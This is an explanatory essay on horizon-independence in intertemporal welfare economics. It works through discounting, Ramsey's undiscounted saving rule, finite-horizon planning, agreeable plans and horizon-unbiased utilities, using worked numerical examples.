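# Horizon-Independence in Utility Functions: Weighing Present Good Against the Distant Future

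## The choice between present good and a far larger future good

A society that can use its wealth now or leave it to grow needs some way of comparing welfare at different dates. Economists and philosophers usually use a utility function over time, a formula that turns the welfare of every year or generation into one score for the whole future. The best plan is the one with the highest score, but which plan that is can depend on how far ahead the planner looks. Horizon-independence is, roughly, the requirement that the best choice today should not depend on whether the planner counts fifty years, a thousand years or all of them. Much of the modern work descends from a 1928 paper in which Frank Ramsey asked how much of its output a nation should save, as the economist Partha Dasgupta recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019).

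Suppose a community has £100,000 for eye operations and must decide when to spend it. Assume that an operation always costs £1,000 and does a patient the same amount of good, and that there are always enough patients. The money pays for 100 operations if the community spends it today. If the community invests it at 5% a year, it pays for 105 operations next year, about 13,000 in a century and about 1.7 million in two centuries.

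Benjamin Franklin faced this choice in real life. In his will he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, for the cities to lend to young tradesmen at 5% interest. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *What “Miracle of Compound Interest”?*, he estimated that each gift would grow to £131,000 in a hundred years. The cities were then to spend £100,000 on public works and let the rest grow for another century, to £4,061,000.

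### Two opposite failures

Suppose the community only counts operations and does not care when they happen. It prefers 105 operations next year to 100 today, so it waits. Next year it faces the same choice with slightly larger numbers, and it waits again. Waiting looks better every year, so nobody ever gets an operation. If people can spread the wealth over many years instead of spending it all at once, the same indifference to timing causes a milder failure. Under the saving rule that Ramsey derived, with no discounting, each generation may have to save most of what it produces.

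The obvious remedy is to give later operations less weight. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) compares such choices across biology, economics and machine learning, and reduces them to a comparison between the reward's growth rate and the discount rate. It is better to wait while the reward is growing faster than the discount rate, and to act when the two rates are equal. An agent following this rule never acts if the reward always grows faster, and acts immediately if it always grows more slowly.

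The community's best choice therefore changes abruptly at a discount rate of 5%. If it discounts operations at 4.9% a year, it should wait forever, and at 5.1% it should spend everything today. Waiting for a limited time is best only if the reward's percentage growth slows over time. Tannira and Bettencourt find that, at a 5% discount rate, a reward that grows by a fixed amount each year is best collected in year 20.

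So the community could stop waiting by choosing a discount rate of 5.1%. But if it applies that rate to everything that happens later, the distant future counts for almost nothing. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1981) noted that at 5%, effects on people's welfare next year count for more than a thousand times as much as effects 200 years from now. Lower rates only delay the problem. At 1%, one operation today outweighs 20,000 operations a thousand years from now, and the rate is still too low to stop the community from waiting.

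### Streams, weights and horizons

A utility stream is a list of welfare levels, one for each period or generation from now on. If each operation adds one unit of welfare and nothing else changes, spending today gives the stream (100, 0, 0, …), waiting a year gives (0, 105, 0, …), and never spending gives (0, 0, 0, …). The list may be infinite, as it is in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (Dubey and Laguzzi, 2026). A planner counts consequences only up to the planning horizon, T, a date that can be finite or infinite.

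A discount factor is the weight on a good at a given date. In the standard framework, which Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, sets out, the planner takes the welfare at each time t, multiplies it by a weight Δ(t), and adds up the results. In yearly form:

V = Δ(0)·u₀ + Δ(1)·u₁ + Δ(2)·u₂ + …

The formula does not require the weights to fall over time. As Greaves points out, Δ(t) could be 1 at every date, which makes V the plain sum of welfare. With a constant yearly discount rate δ, the weight is Δ(t) = 1/(1 + δ)ᵗ, which shrinks by the same proportion every year.

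Two conditions on how to rank streams come up often. Impartiality, which economists also call finite anonymity, requires that swapping the welfare of two generations leaves a stream equally good. The Pareto principle requires that a stream is better if some generation gains and none loses. *How rare are the properties of binary relations?* (2022) notes that this is the strongest version of the principle. Among the weaker versions, the one Dubey and Laguzzi call weak Pareto applies only when every generation gains.

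Both conditions seem hard to reject, but together with the ordinary assumption that "better than" is transitive, they recreate the community's problem without anyone adding up good across years. By impartiality, (100, 0, 0, …) is exactly as good as (0, 100, 0, …). By the Pareto principle, (0, 105, 0, …) is better than (0, 100, 0, …). So waiting a year is better than spending today. The same two steps show that waiting two years is better than waiting one, and so on for every later year. Yet waiting forever produces (0, 0, 0, …), which is worse than any of the other streams by the Pareto principle. Beyond these assumptions, the argument needs only a resource that keeps growing until someone spends it.

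### Why a later good might count for less

People have several different reasons for discounting the future, and it is easy to argue at cross purposes by lumping them together.

One reason to discount the future is that later people may be richer. An extra £100 does less for someone on £60,000 a year than for someone on £20,000, so if incomes are rising, £100 given in fifty years will probably do less good than £100 given now. This is a reason to discount money and goods, but not welfare. John Broome's *Discounting the Future* (1994) points out that economists typically discount commodities, the things people buy and sell, while philosophers typically have people's well-being in mind, and that there are sound reasons to discount most commodities.

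Economists use separate discount rates for goods and welfare. In the formula that Dasgupta gives in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the consumption discount rate, which applies to goods, equals δ + σg. The discount rate on welfare is δ, the yearly growth of consumption is g, and σ measures how fast an extra unit of consumption loses value as people grow richer. With g at 2% and σ at 1, goods lose 2% of their weight each year even if δ is zero. This reason for discounting applies to most commodities, though perhaps not all. An eye operation may well benefit a rich patient as much as a poor one, in which case growing wealth is no reason to discount the community's future eye operations.

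A future good may also never arrive. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) build a model in which nobody is impatient by temperament, but humanity has a constant chance M of dying out each year. A family line that replaces each dying generation with a new one of the same size should weight welfare t years ahead by (1 − M)ᵗ, the probability that humanity survives that long. If M is 0.1%, welfare a thousand years from now gets a weight of about 37%. A purely selfish person would discount faster, because they would also count the chance of dying before humanity does.

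Franklin's gifts faced a smaller version of the same risk. By 1907 the Philadelphia fund held $172,350, less than a quarter of what he had projected. Philanthropy Roundtable partly blames the decline of the apprenticeship system he had built the scheme around. In 1990, at the end of the second century, about $2 million remained in Philadelphia and almost $5 million in Boston.

Pure time preference, which means giving welfare less weight only because it comes later and not because of growing wealth or uncertainty, is hard to identify from people's behaviour. Tannira and Bettencourt show that an observer cannot tell whether a reward is growing more slowly or a person is discounting faster. Estimates of the rate also differ. Growiec and Prettner cite a meta-analysis of experiments with a mean of about 33% a year, whereas models of whole economies typically use about 5%. Even a reliable measurement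 would leave open whether people are right to be that impatient, particularly when the losses fall on somebody else.

### Sidgwick's claim and its critics

Henry Sidgwick gave the classic statement against pure time preference in *The Methods of Ethics* (1907). As a utilitarian, he judged acts by the total happiness they produce. He asks how far to consider posterity when its interests seem to conflict with those of the living, and answers that, from a universal point of view, "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness". He allows one exception for uncertainty, because it is harder to be sure how an act will affect later people, or whether those people will exist.

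Earlier in the book, Sidgwick makes a parallel claim about a single life, that a person should care equally about present and later moments, again allowing for differences in certainty. He adds that a week ten years from now might matter more than a week now, because the person may by then have greater means or a greater capacity for happiness. The economists' point about wealth runs the opposite way because it concerns how little an extra pound would add to the richer week, while Sidgwick is considering how good that week is as a whole. In both cases, the weight given to the later time depends on what it contains, not on its date.

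Sidgwick presents the principle about a single life as self-evident, like a mathematical axiom, and the one about posterity as clear. This won't persuade anyone who lacks the intuition, but many philosophers have it. Parfit held that a mere difference in timing is morally neutral. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, reports broad agreement among moral philosophers that the rate of pure time preference should be zero. He suspects, however, that they reached this view by neglecting agent-relative reasons, which depend on who is acting, like a parent's reasons to favour their own child.

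Economists have tended to favour discounting future welfare, according to Dasgupta in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though he admits that he is generalizing wildly. One argument he gives for their side is that, because capital is productive, a unit saved today yields more than a unit later. The passage of time therefore already favours later generations, and discounting their welfare might even things up. This worry about fairness to the living is reasonable, but it gives no reason to think that later welfare matters less, and a discount rate is a roundabout way of expressing that worry.

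### What a good answer has to do

Sidgwick allows discounting for uncertainty, but with these numbers uncertainty alone would not give the community enough reason to spend now. With a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, the expected number of operations still rises by about 4.9% for every year of delay. Extinction would have to be nearly 5% likely each year for spending at once to be better, and at that level humanity would have an even chance of dying out within about fifteen years. A pure time preference of about 4.9% a year would also end the waiting, but it would mean valuing welfare a thousand years from now at less than a billionth of a billionth of welfare today.

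The question is whether any utility function can do better. It would sometimes have to favor using resources now, even though they would have grown if saved, and it could not require living people to give up nearly everything they have. It also could not let the value of an enormous benefit shrink to nothing merely because the benefit lies in the distant future. And it would have to meet these conditions without relying on an arbitrary end date.

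That last condition matters, even though practical plans often have end dates, because the end date alone would determine when to spend the money. If the community has a horizon of 50 years, its best plan is to hold the money until year 50 and then pay for about 1,150 operations. With a horizon of 51 years the best date is year 51, and with 200 it is year 200. Franklin's scheme also depends on an arbitrary end date. A third century at 5% would have turned his £4 million into more than £500 million, and compound interest gives no reason to stop after two.

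Dasgupta raises a deeper objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A planner who stops counting at T doesn't know that the world will end then, and so has to decide how much wealth to leave behind. To defend any particular amount, the planner needs a view of what people will do with it after T, so the plan covers those years after all. Choosing a later T leads to the same problem.

An end date with a reason behind it differs from an arbitrary one. If the community knew that a cheap cure would make the operations pointless in 50 years, it could include that date in its plan and would have good reason to spend the money before then.

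## What it means for advice not to depend on the planning horizon

"Horizon-independence" has no settled technical meaning, so the definition here is a stipulation. Take a utility function and a set of opportunities, such as wealth that earns 5% a year. Choose an end date T, find the plan with the highest score up to T, and note what it prescribes for the first year. Then move T further off and solve the problem again. The advice is horizon-independent if it meets two conditions:

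1. The prescription for the first year settles down as T grows, and so does the prescription for every other early year. In symbols, if aₜ(T) is what the best plan for end date T prescribes in year t, then aₜ(T) approaches a limit aₜ as T goes to infinity.
2. The plan made up of these limits, (a₀, a₁, a₂, …), is acceptable.

At a minimum, a plan is acceptable only if no other available plan is better by the Pareto principle. It should also avoid both extreme sacrifice by the living and neglect of the distant future. How much sacrifice or neglect is too much is a moral question that taking limits won't answer.

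The community with £100,000 for eye operations shows why the definition needs its second condition. If the community judges plans only by the number of operations, it should spend nothing in the first year, whatever the end date. This advice converges as the end date moves later, but the limiting plan is never to treat anyone.

Whether advice is horizon-independent depends on the opportunities as well as the utility function. The economist Tjalling Koopmans thought that people should consider both when judging a utility function. In his Nobel lecture, *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses* (1975), he argued against settling the discount rate on principle alone, because most decision makers will first want to know what they would do under a given function.

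### A household that lives off its wealth

Suppose a household's only income is the 5% a year it earns on its wealth. At the start of each year it consumes part of the wealth and leaves the rest to grow. It wants to maximize the sum of its yearly utilities over T years. Its utility is logarithmic (the case σ = 1), so a 1% rise in consumption adds the same amount of utility whether the household is rich or poor.

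The best plan is to divide today's wealth into T equal pots, one for each year. The later pots grow for longer and so buy more consumption, but extra consumption adds less utility when a household already consumes more. With logarithmic utility, these two effects cancel exactly. The household therefore consumes 1/T of its wealth in the first year. As T grows, this share approaches zero, and the limiting plan is to consume nothing in any year.

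Changing the discount factor or σ changes the result. These are the shares of wealth that the household consumes in the first year:

| Utility function | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1, no discounting | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| σ = 1, discount factor 0.99 | 10.5% | 1.6% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| σ = 2, no discounting | 11.1% | 2.6% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| σ = 0.5, no discounting | 8.0% | 0.04% | almost 0 | 0 |

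All four rows come from one formula:

first-year share = (1 − q) / (1 − qᵀ), where q = (1.05^(1−σ) / (1 + δ))^(1/σ)

Here q is the ratio of each year's pot to the previous year's. If q is below 1, the pots shrink, and the household can fill infinitely many while keeping a decent first one. If q is 1, the pots are equal and the formula reduces to 1/T. If q is above 1, later pots are larger, and the first one shrinks toward zero even faster as T grows.

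So the advice settles on a positive share only if δ is more than about (1 − σ) × 5%. With σ = 0, each extra unit of consumption is worth as much as the last, and the threshold is the 5% at which the community switched from waiting forever to spending at once. With σ = 0.5 it is about 2.5%, and with σ = 1 any positive rate is enough. With σ = 2 the household needs no discounting, because utility has a ceiling and the household will be so rich in later years that consuming more then would add very little utility.

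Either discounting or strong enough curvature can therefore make the advice converge, but the limiting plans are still demanding. With a discount factor of 0.99, the household eventually reinvests about 80% of what its wealth earns each year. With σ = 2 and no discounting, it reinvests about half. Neither plan wastes anything, but someone might reasonably object to reinvesting 80%.

### What happens near a fixed end date

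The household could avoid planning for an infinite future by choosing an end date and sticking to it. Suppose it has logarithmic utility, does not discount, and plans for 100 years. It consumes 1% of its wealth in the first year, and its wealth grows until about 20 years before the end, when it has nearly ten times what it started with. It then spends all of it by the end of year 100, consuming 1.25 times its original wealth in the final year alone and leaving nothing for year 101.

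Koopmans objected to fixed end dates using the example of an economy whose population grows by 3% a year, with a planner who counts everyone's utility. Over an infinite future, no best plan exists unless the planner discounts at 3% or more. A planner who uses a zero rate can get an answer by ending the plan after a century, but this leads to what Koopmans called "an irrational and arbitrary pile-up of consumption" towards the end, while the capital runs out. Requiring the planner to leave some capital behind may not prevent this, because the required amount may be too small to rule out the pile-up.

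Another objection to an end date is that it is unfair. It gives full weight to every year before T and none to any year after, which is a rather extreme form of discounting. According to Dutta's *On Specifying the Parameters of a Development Plan* (1991), the economist Arthur Pigou and the philosopher John Rawls rejected finite horizons in social planning as biased against later generations.

A household that makes a new plan every year, always looking the same number of years ahead, never reaches the splurge. But whether its wealth grows or shrinks then depends on how far ahead it looks. If it looks 10 years ahead, it consumes 10% of its wealth each year, and the wealth shrinks by 5.5% a year. If it looks 100 years ahead, it consumes 1%, and the wealth grows by about 4% a year. The switch from shrinking to growing comes at 21 years, and nothing in the household's utility function favours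 a horizon shorter or longer than that.

Some economists would still rather give up the infinite horizon than their ethical views. One said so in the discussion of a paper by Koopmans at a Vatican study week, which Spear and Young's *Optimum Savings and Optimal Growth* dates to October 1963. According to the published record, *Semaine d'étude sur le rôle de l'analyse économétrique*, this participant thought that infinite horizons were only a convenience, and that if they made certain ethical goals impossible to pursue, that was a reason to change the model. The same participant granted that economists had probably adopted infinite horizons because any finite one is arbitrary and leaves open how much capital should remain at the end. Horizon-independence is a compromise between these positions, in which the planner solves only finite problems but doesn't trust an answer unless it still holds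 when the end date changes.

### When long plans agree about the early years

Dutta distinguishes insensitivity from continuity. Insensitivity, the first condition in the definition above, means that the best plans for different distant end dates are close to each other in the early years. Continuity, which is one way of meeting the second condition, means that those plans are close to a best plan for the infinite future.

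Insensitivity is easy to get in an economy with a single good. Dutta reports a theorem that William Brock proved in 1971 and Tapan Mitra extended in 1983. The theorem assumes that extra investment never becomes more productive as the total grows, and that extra consumption loses value as people consume more. Under these assumptions, moving the end date further off never lowers investment in any period. Since people can't invest more than they have, investment in each early period must approach a limit as the horizon grows.

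The advice may converge to a terrible plan, though. Dutta's example is a cake that neither grows nor spoils. Someone who wants to spread the pleasure over T years eats 1/T of the cake each year, and in the limit never eats any. Brock and Mitra also showed that this can't happen if the infinite problem has a best plan, judged by comparing running totals of utility, because the finite plans then converge to that best plan. Their result doesn't cover the cake problem, which has no best plan.

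The household's problem arises partly because its return stays at 5% however much it saves. In *Treating the Future Equally*, Cai and Nitta kept logarithmic utility and a zero discount rate but assumed diminishing returns. In their model, capital k produces output kᵅ, where α is less than 1, and wears out completely each period. As the plan gets longer, the best first-period saving rate approaches α. If α is one third, their formula gives a rate of 25% for a plan covering two periods, 30.8% for three and 33.2% for six, against a limit of 33.3%. Diminishing returns are therefore a third way to get convergence, besides discounting and curvature.

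Long horizons can also make the final stock of capital less important. Brock and Mitra's theorem covers this too, for final stocks below a certain size. Suppose the household with σ = 2 must end the plan with its original wealth intact. This requirement cuts first-year consumption from 11.1% of wealth to 4.3% in a ten-year plan, but only from 2.64% to 2.62% in a hundred-year plan.

Dutta points out that insensitivity would be of little practical use if the first three periods of a plan settled only once the plan covered three million periods. He found no general results on the speed of convergence. The speed varies a good deal even in the household's case. With a 100-year horizon, the household with σ = 2 is within a tenth of its limiting share, while the one with a discount factor of 0.99 still consumes over 50% more than its limit.

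With more than one good, even the first condition can fail. In one of Dutta's examples, people benefit from one good only in odd-numbered periods and from another only in even-numbered periods, and they benefit more the later they consume either good. They can convert one good into the other only at the start. The best plan is to convert everything into the good that benefits them in the final period, so adding one period to the horizon reverses the first step, however distant the end date is.

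In another of his examples, people can either live on one unit of output per period forever or put all their resources into a stock that grows until they consume it and is always larger than the number of periods that have passed. For every finite end date, it is best to choose the stock and consume it at the end, so all the finite plans agree on the first step. Yet over an infinite future the steady output is better, because its running total eventually passes that of any plan that consumes the stock at some date. This example is more worrying because comparing longer and longer finite plans would never reveal the mistake.

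Economists have proved more general results for economies with many goods, but only by restricting the utility function. Maćkowiak, in *Sensitivity of optimal paths with respect to horizon length*, shows that early investment and consumption converge as the horizon lengthens, even when technology changes over time, if the final stock is sustainable. The proof assumes a kind of continuity in the utility function, which means roughly that two plans that agree for long enough must get nearly the same score, whatever happens afterwards. Discounting has this effect, and anyone who objects to discounting because it makes the distant future negligible will probably object to the assumption too.

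### Agreeable plans

Peter Hammond and James Mirrlees approached the problem differently in 1973. People only need to choose the opening stretch of a plan now, which Hammond calls an "overture" in an abstract on the University of Warwick's *Growth and Exhaustible Resources* page. A plan is agreeable if people with different end dates in mind could all accept its opening while giving up almost nothing, provided those dates are distant enough.

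Ohsumi (1992), in *Characterization of Agreeable Plans in an Economy with Heterogeneous Capital Goods*, gives the exact definition. People follow a plan through an opening period, then switch to the best continuation for an end date T. The plan is agreeable if, for any opening period and any tolerance, however small, they lose no more than the tolerance compared with planning for T from the start, for every late enough T.

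This test reveals the logarithmic household's problem without a separate condition on what is acceptable. Suppose the household consumes 1% of its wealth in the first year and then does the best it can. It loses nothing if the end date is 100 years away, about 7 units of utility if it is 1,000 years away, and about 95 if it is 10,000 years away. The same happens with any other positive share, and consuming nothing in the first year is infinitely bad under logarithmic utility, so the household has no agreeable plan. With σ = 2, the agreeable plan is to consume 2.4% of its wealth every year.

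Hammond found that in many cases the limit of the finite plans is agreeable. If production shows no increasing returns and welfare is strictly concave, this limit is also the only plan that can be agreeable. But Dutta considers this literature largely inconclusive, because agreeable plans could be shown to exist, or be related to optimal ones, only in very special cases.

Agreeable plans also assume that people learn the end date well in advance. Larsen and Yu (2010), in *Horizon dependence of utility optimizers in incomplete models*, study an investor who cares only about wealth on a final date. They find that moving that date slightly makes little difference to how well the investor can do, but that unexpectedly having to stop slightly early can be ruinous. In the market they construct, a favourable event is certain to happen before the final date but may come at the last moment, and the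 best strategy leaves the investor almost penniless until then. The expected loss from stopping early has no limit if σ is above 1, though investors with logarithmic utility are safe.

### Stationarity, time consistency and impartiality

Stationarity, time consistency and impartiality between generations sound similar to horizon-independence, but each of the four properties can hold without the other three. Stationarity means that delaying two streams by the same amount never changes which of them a planner prefers. Koopmans used it as an axiom in his 1960 work on impatience. Time consistency means that a plan that looks best today still looks best when its later steps fall due.

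Suppose the community's officials discount operations at 1% a year, but next year's officials will use 6%. Today's ranking is stationary because the rate is constant, but it isn't impartial. Since 1% is less than 5%, the best plan under this ranking is to hold the money until the end date, whenever that is. The ranking isn't time consistent either, because next year's officials will spend everything at once.

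Time consistency can hold on its own if the founders of the fund fix a weight for each calendar year and every later official uses the same weights. Suppose an operation in year n of the fund counts for 100/(100 + n). Later officials have no reason to revise the plan, but the ranking isn't stationary. It places 1,000 operations in year 0 ahead of 1,007 in year 1, but 1,007 in year 101 ahead of 1,000 in year 100. The ranking isn't impartial either. The community still waits until the end date because the weights never fall by more than 1% a year.

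A planner who adds up welfare and then subtracts half the gap between the best-off and worst-off generations is impartial. This planner scores (8, 8) at 16 and (6, 13) at 15.5, and so prefers the first. But if both streams begin with an earlier generation at 20, the scores become 30 and 32, and the preference reverses. The ranking is therefore not stationary. It is also not time consistent, because once that earlier generation has gone, a planner who looks only forward will prefer (8, 8) again. For the eye operations, the rule halves the score of every possible date, so waiting is still best.

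Suppose the household with logarithmic utility and a discount factor of 0.99 also halves the weight of every year except the current one. The share of its wealth that it consumes in the first year is 18.9% for a 10-year horizon, 3.1% for 100 years and 2.0% for 1,000, and it stays at about 2.0% for longer horizons. The advice converges to a plan that wastes nothing, even though the ranking is not impartial, stationary or time consistent. The household plans to consume only 1% of its wealth next year, but when that year comes it will favour the present again and consume 2%.

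The properties can also hold at the same time. The plain sum of utilities is impartial, stationary and time consistent for any shared end date, and with σ = 2 the household's advice also converges.

### Horizon-unbiased utilities in finance

The closest existing term is "horizon-unbiased", from mathematical finance. Henderson and Hobson (2006), in *Horizon-Unbiased Utility Functions*, consider an investor who must decide when to sell a single indivisible asset and can invest other wealth in the financial market in the meantime. Henderson and Hobson want the choice of date to depend on the asset, not on a preference for early or late dates accidentally built into the utility function.

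Their test is to take the asset away. A problem has no preferred horizon if the investor could then achieve the same expected utility at every date. For a standard family of utility functions with risk aversion R, which plays the same role as σ, this fixes the discount rate at

β = (1 − R)(r + λ²/2R)

where r is the interest rate and λ measures how well the market rewards risk. With a higher rate than β, the investor would want to stop immediately even with nothing to sell. With a lower rate, the investor would want to wait as long as possible.

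This is nearly the opposite of what the household needs. Without a risky investment, λ is zero, so β equals (1 − σ)r, the threshold at which the household's first-year share becomes 1/T. An investor who doesn't mind when a single payoff comes has no reason to favour any year when spreading consumption, so they divide the wealth equally among the years. A utility function that is horizon-unbiased for the investor therefore gives the household a first-year share that keeps falling toward zero as the horizon T grows.

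Endless waiting can return even in the investor's own problem. If R is above 1 and the market rewards risk, Henderson and Hobson's function is unbiased for every finite horizon but not for an infinite one. With no limit on the waiting time, the investor can bring expected utility as close as they like to its upper bound by waiting for better and better moments to stop.

*Explicit Description of HARA Forward Utilities and Their Optimal Portfolios* (2013) places this idea among "forward utilities", which start from today's preferences and extend them into the future instead of working backwards from a final date. *Horizon-unbiased Investment with Ambiguity* (2019) develops a version for investors who are unsure of the market's average return and volatility. El Karoui, Hillairet and Mrad (2018), in *Ramsey Rule with Progressive Utility in Long Term Yield Curves Modeling*, apply a related notion,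 progressive utility, to very long-term interest rates. A progressive utility changes as new information arrives but stays consistent with the investments available. El Karoui and colleagues contrast it with the classical method, in which the best plan depends on the chosen horizon.

Being able to revise preferences as people learn more is useful for decisions that run over centuries. But Henderson and Hobson's function combines the investor's preferences with the returns on offer, so a change in interest rates changes the weight on later wealth. They are clear that the function does not directly represent what the investor cares about. Sidgwick asked how much the happiness of later people should count, and interest rates have no obvious bearing on that.

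## Adding up welfare without discounting, and how much it asks the present to save

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) made strong simplifying assumptions to work out how much a nation should save. The community lasts forever, and its population and tastes never change. Its technology improves only as a by-product of growing wealth, and no war or earthquake destroys its capital. Later generations save for the same reasons as earlier ones, so none squanders its inheritance. Ramsey also gave later enjoyment the same weight as present enjoyment, because he thought that discounting it was "ethically indefensible" and came only from a weak imagination.

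### The distance from bliss

Without discounting, many plans for an endless future have an infinite total of welfare, and a planner can't rank infinite totals by size. Ramsey avoided this problem by adding up a different quantity. He assumed that economic causes alone can make people only so well off, and he called the highest rate of enjoyment they can reach or approach "bliss". People might reach bliss at some definite level of wealth, either because more capital would add nothing to their income or leisure, or because they could not enjoy life any more. Or they might get ever closer to bliss without reaching it.

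The best plan has the smallest total shortfall from bliss. Suppose bliss is 8 units of enjoyment a year. A plan that gives 3, 5 and 7 units in its first three years and 8 in every later year falls short by 5 + 3 + 1 = 9 units. A plan that gives 4, 4 and 6 units and then 8 every year after falls short by 10, so it is slightly worse. A plan that gives 5 units every year has an infinite shortfall, and Ramsey counted any such plan as infinitely worse than the other two.

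The community must therefore save enough to reach bliss or get indefinitely close to it, though it need not save everything. Saving more brings people closer to bliss sooner but leaves them less to enjoy on the way.

### Keynes's argument and the family with £500

The economist John Maynard Keynes showed Ramsey a simple way to find the right balance. Suppose the best plan is to save £z this year, and the community spends one extra pound instead. It now needs 1/z of a year longer to save what it meant to save, and everything afterwards happens 1/z of a year late. So it spends that extra time at its present rate of enjoyment, U, and loses the same amount of time at bliss, B. The extra pound costs (B − U)/z units of enjoyment in all. On the best plan this cost must equal the pound's benefit, which is the marginal utility of consumption, u. If the two differed, the community could gain by spending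 a little more or a little less. This gives Ramsey's rule:

z × u = B − U

Saving multiplied by marginal utility should equal the shortfall from bliss.

Ramsey illustrated the rule with a family that has £500 a year. He supposed that spending £150 brings 2 units of utility, £200 brings 3, £300 brings 4, £500 brings 5, £1,000 brings 6, £2,000 brings 7, and £5,000 brings 8, which is bliss. The family should spend about £200 and save about £300. At £200 it is 5 units short of bliss, and an extra pound is worth about 1/60 of a unit. Multiplying that by the £300 saved also gives 5, as the rule requires. Spending one more pound would delay bliss by 1/300 of a year, or a little over a day.

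The utility figures were only an illustration, but Ramsey granted that his rule calls for far more saving than anyone would normally suggest. He also pointed out that, oddly, the rate of return doesn't appear in the rule. The family should save £300 whether its savings earn 1% or 10%, as long as the return isn't zero and bliss stays the same. Keynes's argument explains why, since saving a pound less sets the family back by the same fraction of a year however fast its wealth grows afterwards.

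Ramsey thought that some of his simplifications made the answer too low. A growing population is a reason to save more, and so are inventions that will give people new things to enjoy. Inventions that make income easier to earn are a reason to save less. He considered wars and earthquakes the most serious omission, because they can destroy savings as well as the interest on them.

### A constant share of income

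The rule becomes simpler if capital always earns the same return, μ, and σ is constant and above 1. Utility then has a ceiling, which can serve as bliss. If U = −1/C^(σ−1), where C is consumption, bliss is zero, the shortfall is 1/C^(σ−1) and marginal utility is (σ − 1)/C^σ. Ramsey's rule then gives saving of z = C/(σ − 1), which is 1/σ of income. With σ = 2, people save a pound for every pound they consume, which is why the household in the previous section reinvested about half of what its wealth earned when it did not discount.

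Keynes's shortcut fails if people discount, because a delay then changes the weight on everything that follows. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dasgupta derives the general formula another way. On the best plan, the consumption discount rate, δ + σg, must equal the return on investment, μ. If the return were higher, people could gain by consuming slightly less now, investing the difference, and consuming the proceeds slightly later. If it were lower, they could gain by doing the opposite. Consumption must therefore grow at the rate g = (μ − δ)/σ.

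This fixes how fast consumption grows but not where it starts. Infinitely many plans have the right growth rate, including plans in which everyone always consumes less than they could. To find the starting level, Dasgupta compares the growth of consumption with the growth of capital. If capital grew more slowly, it would eventually run out. If it grew faster, people could have consumed more at every date. So the two must grow at the same rate. When people save a share s of output, capital grows at sμ, and setting this equal to g gives the best share:

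s* = (μ − δ) / (σμ)

When δ = 0, the saving rate is again 1/σ and doesn't depend on the return. If σ = 1 as well, the formula gives a saving rate of 100%, and no best plan exists.

Dasgupta applies the formula to values of σ and δ that the economists William Cline, William Nordhaus and Nicholas Stern used in their work on climate change. He sets the return at 5%. The last column below, which follows from his figures, gives the time until people consume as much as the first generation could have by saving nothing.

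| Values from | σ | δ | Share of output saved | Yearly growth of consumption | Years to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | 1.5 | 0 | 67% | 3.3% | 33 |
| Nordhaus | 1 | 3% | 40% | 2.0% | 26 |
| Stern | 1 | 0.1% | 98% | 4.9% | 80 |

None of the three recommended these saving rates, and their own models are much more complicated. The table shows only what their values imply in this very simple economy. Dasgupta notes that China has saved 40–45% of its output in recent years, but no country saves 67%. He calls 98% outlandish, especially because the formula gives the same share however poor a country is. At 98%, people who each produce £30,000 a year would have to live on £600.

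Dasgupta defines saving broadly, though, counting education, health, knowledge and ecosystems as capital, along with roads and factories. A 5% return implies a stock of capital worth 20 years of output, compared with about three years in studies limited to produced capital. Official saving rates leave out much of this investment, so they are not quite comparable with the 67%, but a society that saved 98% of its output could hardly feed itself under any definition of saving.

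### Arrow's weak argument for discounting

The economist Kenneth Arrow used figures like these to argue against treating generations equally. *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* (Arrow, 1995) starts with an investment that only the first generation can make. Each unit that generation gives up brings a small benefit to every later one. If generations count equally, the endless gains outweigh the finite loss, so the first generation should always invest more unless it has already invested its entire income.

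Arrow argued that a suitable way of ranking plans should work for any physically possible opportunities, even in this artificial case, where an investment is possible today but not later. He also considered the case where the same investment is available in every period. The principle then requires people to save 1/σ of their income. He cited estimates that put σ at 1.5 or less, which means saving two-thirds or more. Arrow called this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation".

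He called this the weak Koopmans argument, because it objects to very high saving and not only to saving nearly everything. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Adding up welfare impartially requires people to save an excessive share of their income.
2. No sound rule requires that.
3. So adding up welfare impartially is not a sound rule.

Arrow concluded that the rate of pure time preference must be positive, and he tentatively suggested about 1% a year. His conclusion needs a further step, because discounting is only one way to change the rule.

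### Does impartial addition require so much saving?

One reply is that Arrow's value of σ is too low. In *Discounting climate change*, Dasgupta (2008) finds it hard to justify a δ much above zero and would rather raise σ. With a 4% return and δ at 0.1%, his formula gives a saving rate of 97% if σ is 1. The rate falls to about 49% if σ is 2, 32% if it is 3 and 24% if it is 4. He suggests a σ between 2 and 3, or perhaps higher, and cites an estimate of roughly 2 to 4 from American consumer behaviour.

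A higher σ also affects comparisons between people alive today. Dasgupta considers one person who lives on $360 a year and another on $36,000. If σ is 2, a 1% cut for the poorer person is as bad as a 50% cut for the richer one. If σ is 3, it is as bad as a 93% cut. He suspects few people would find even the first comparison reasonable. He gives the test little weight because it ignores how real transfers affect people's incentives. Still, rich countries' small aid budgets don't suggest that they put σ anywhere near 3.

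Asheim and Buchholz (2000) take the reply much further in *The Malleability of Undiscounted Utilitarianism as a Criterion of Intergenerational Justice*. In their simplest example, two generations share 2 units of a good, and each unit the first generation saves becomes 4 units for the second. The plan in which the first generation consumes 1 unit and the second consumes 4 is best if utility is the square root of consumption and the second generation's utility gets half weight. The same plan is best if utility is logarithmic and both generations get equal weight.

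Asheim and Buchholz prove that for any plan that wastes nothing and never lets consumption fall, some utility function makes it the unique best plan without any discounting. The result holds for economies with constant or diminishing returns, and for some that depend on an exhaustible resource. So impartial addition doesn't in itself require heavy saving. But they acknowledge that it gives hardly any guidance until somebody chooses a utility function. Some of the functions in their proof are also peculiar, because they are made of straight segments and stop rising at the plan's highest level of consumption.

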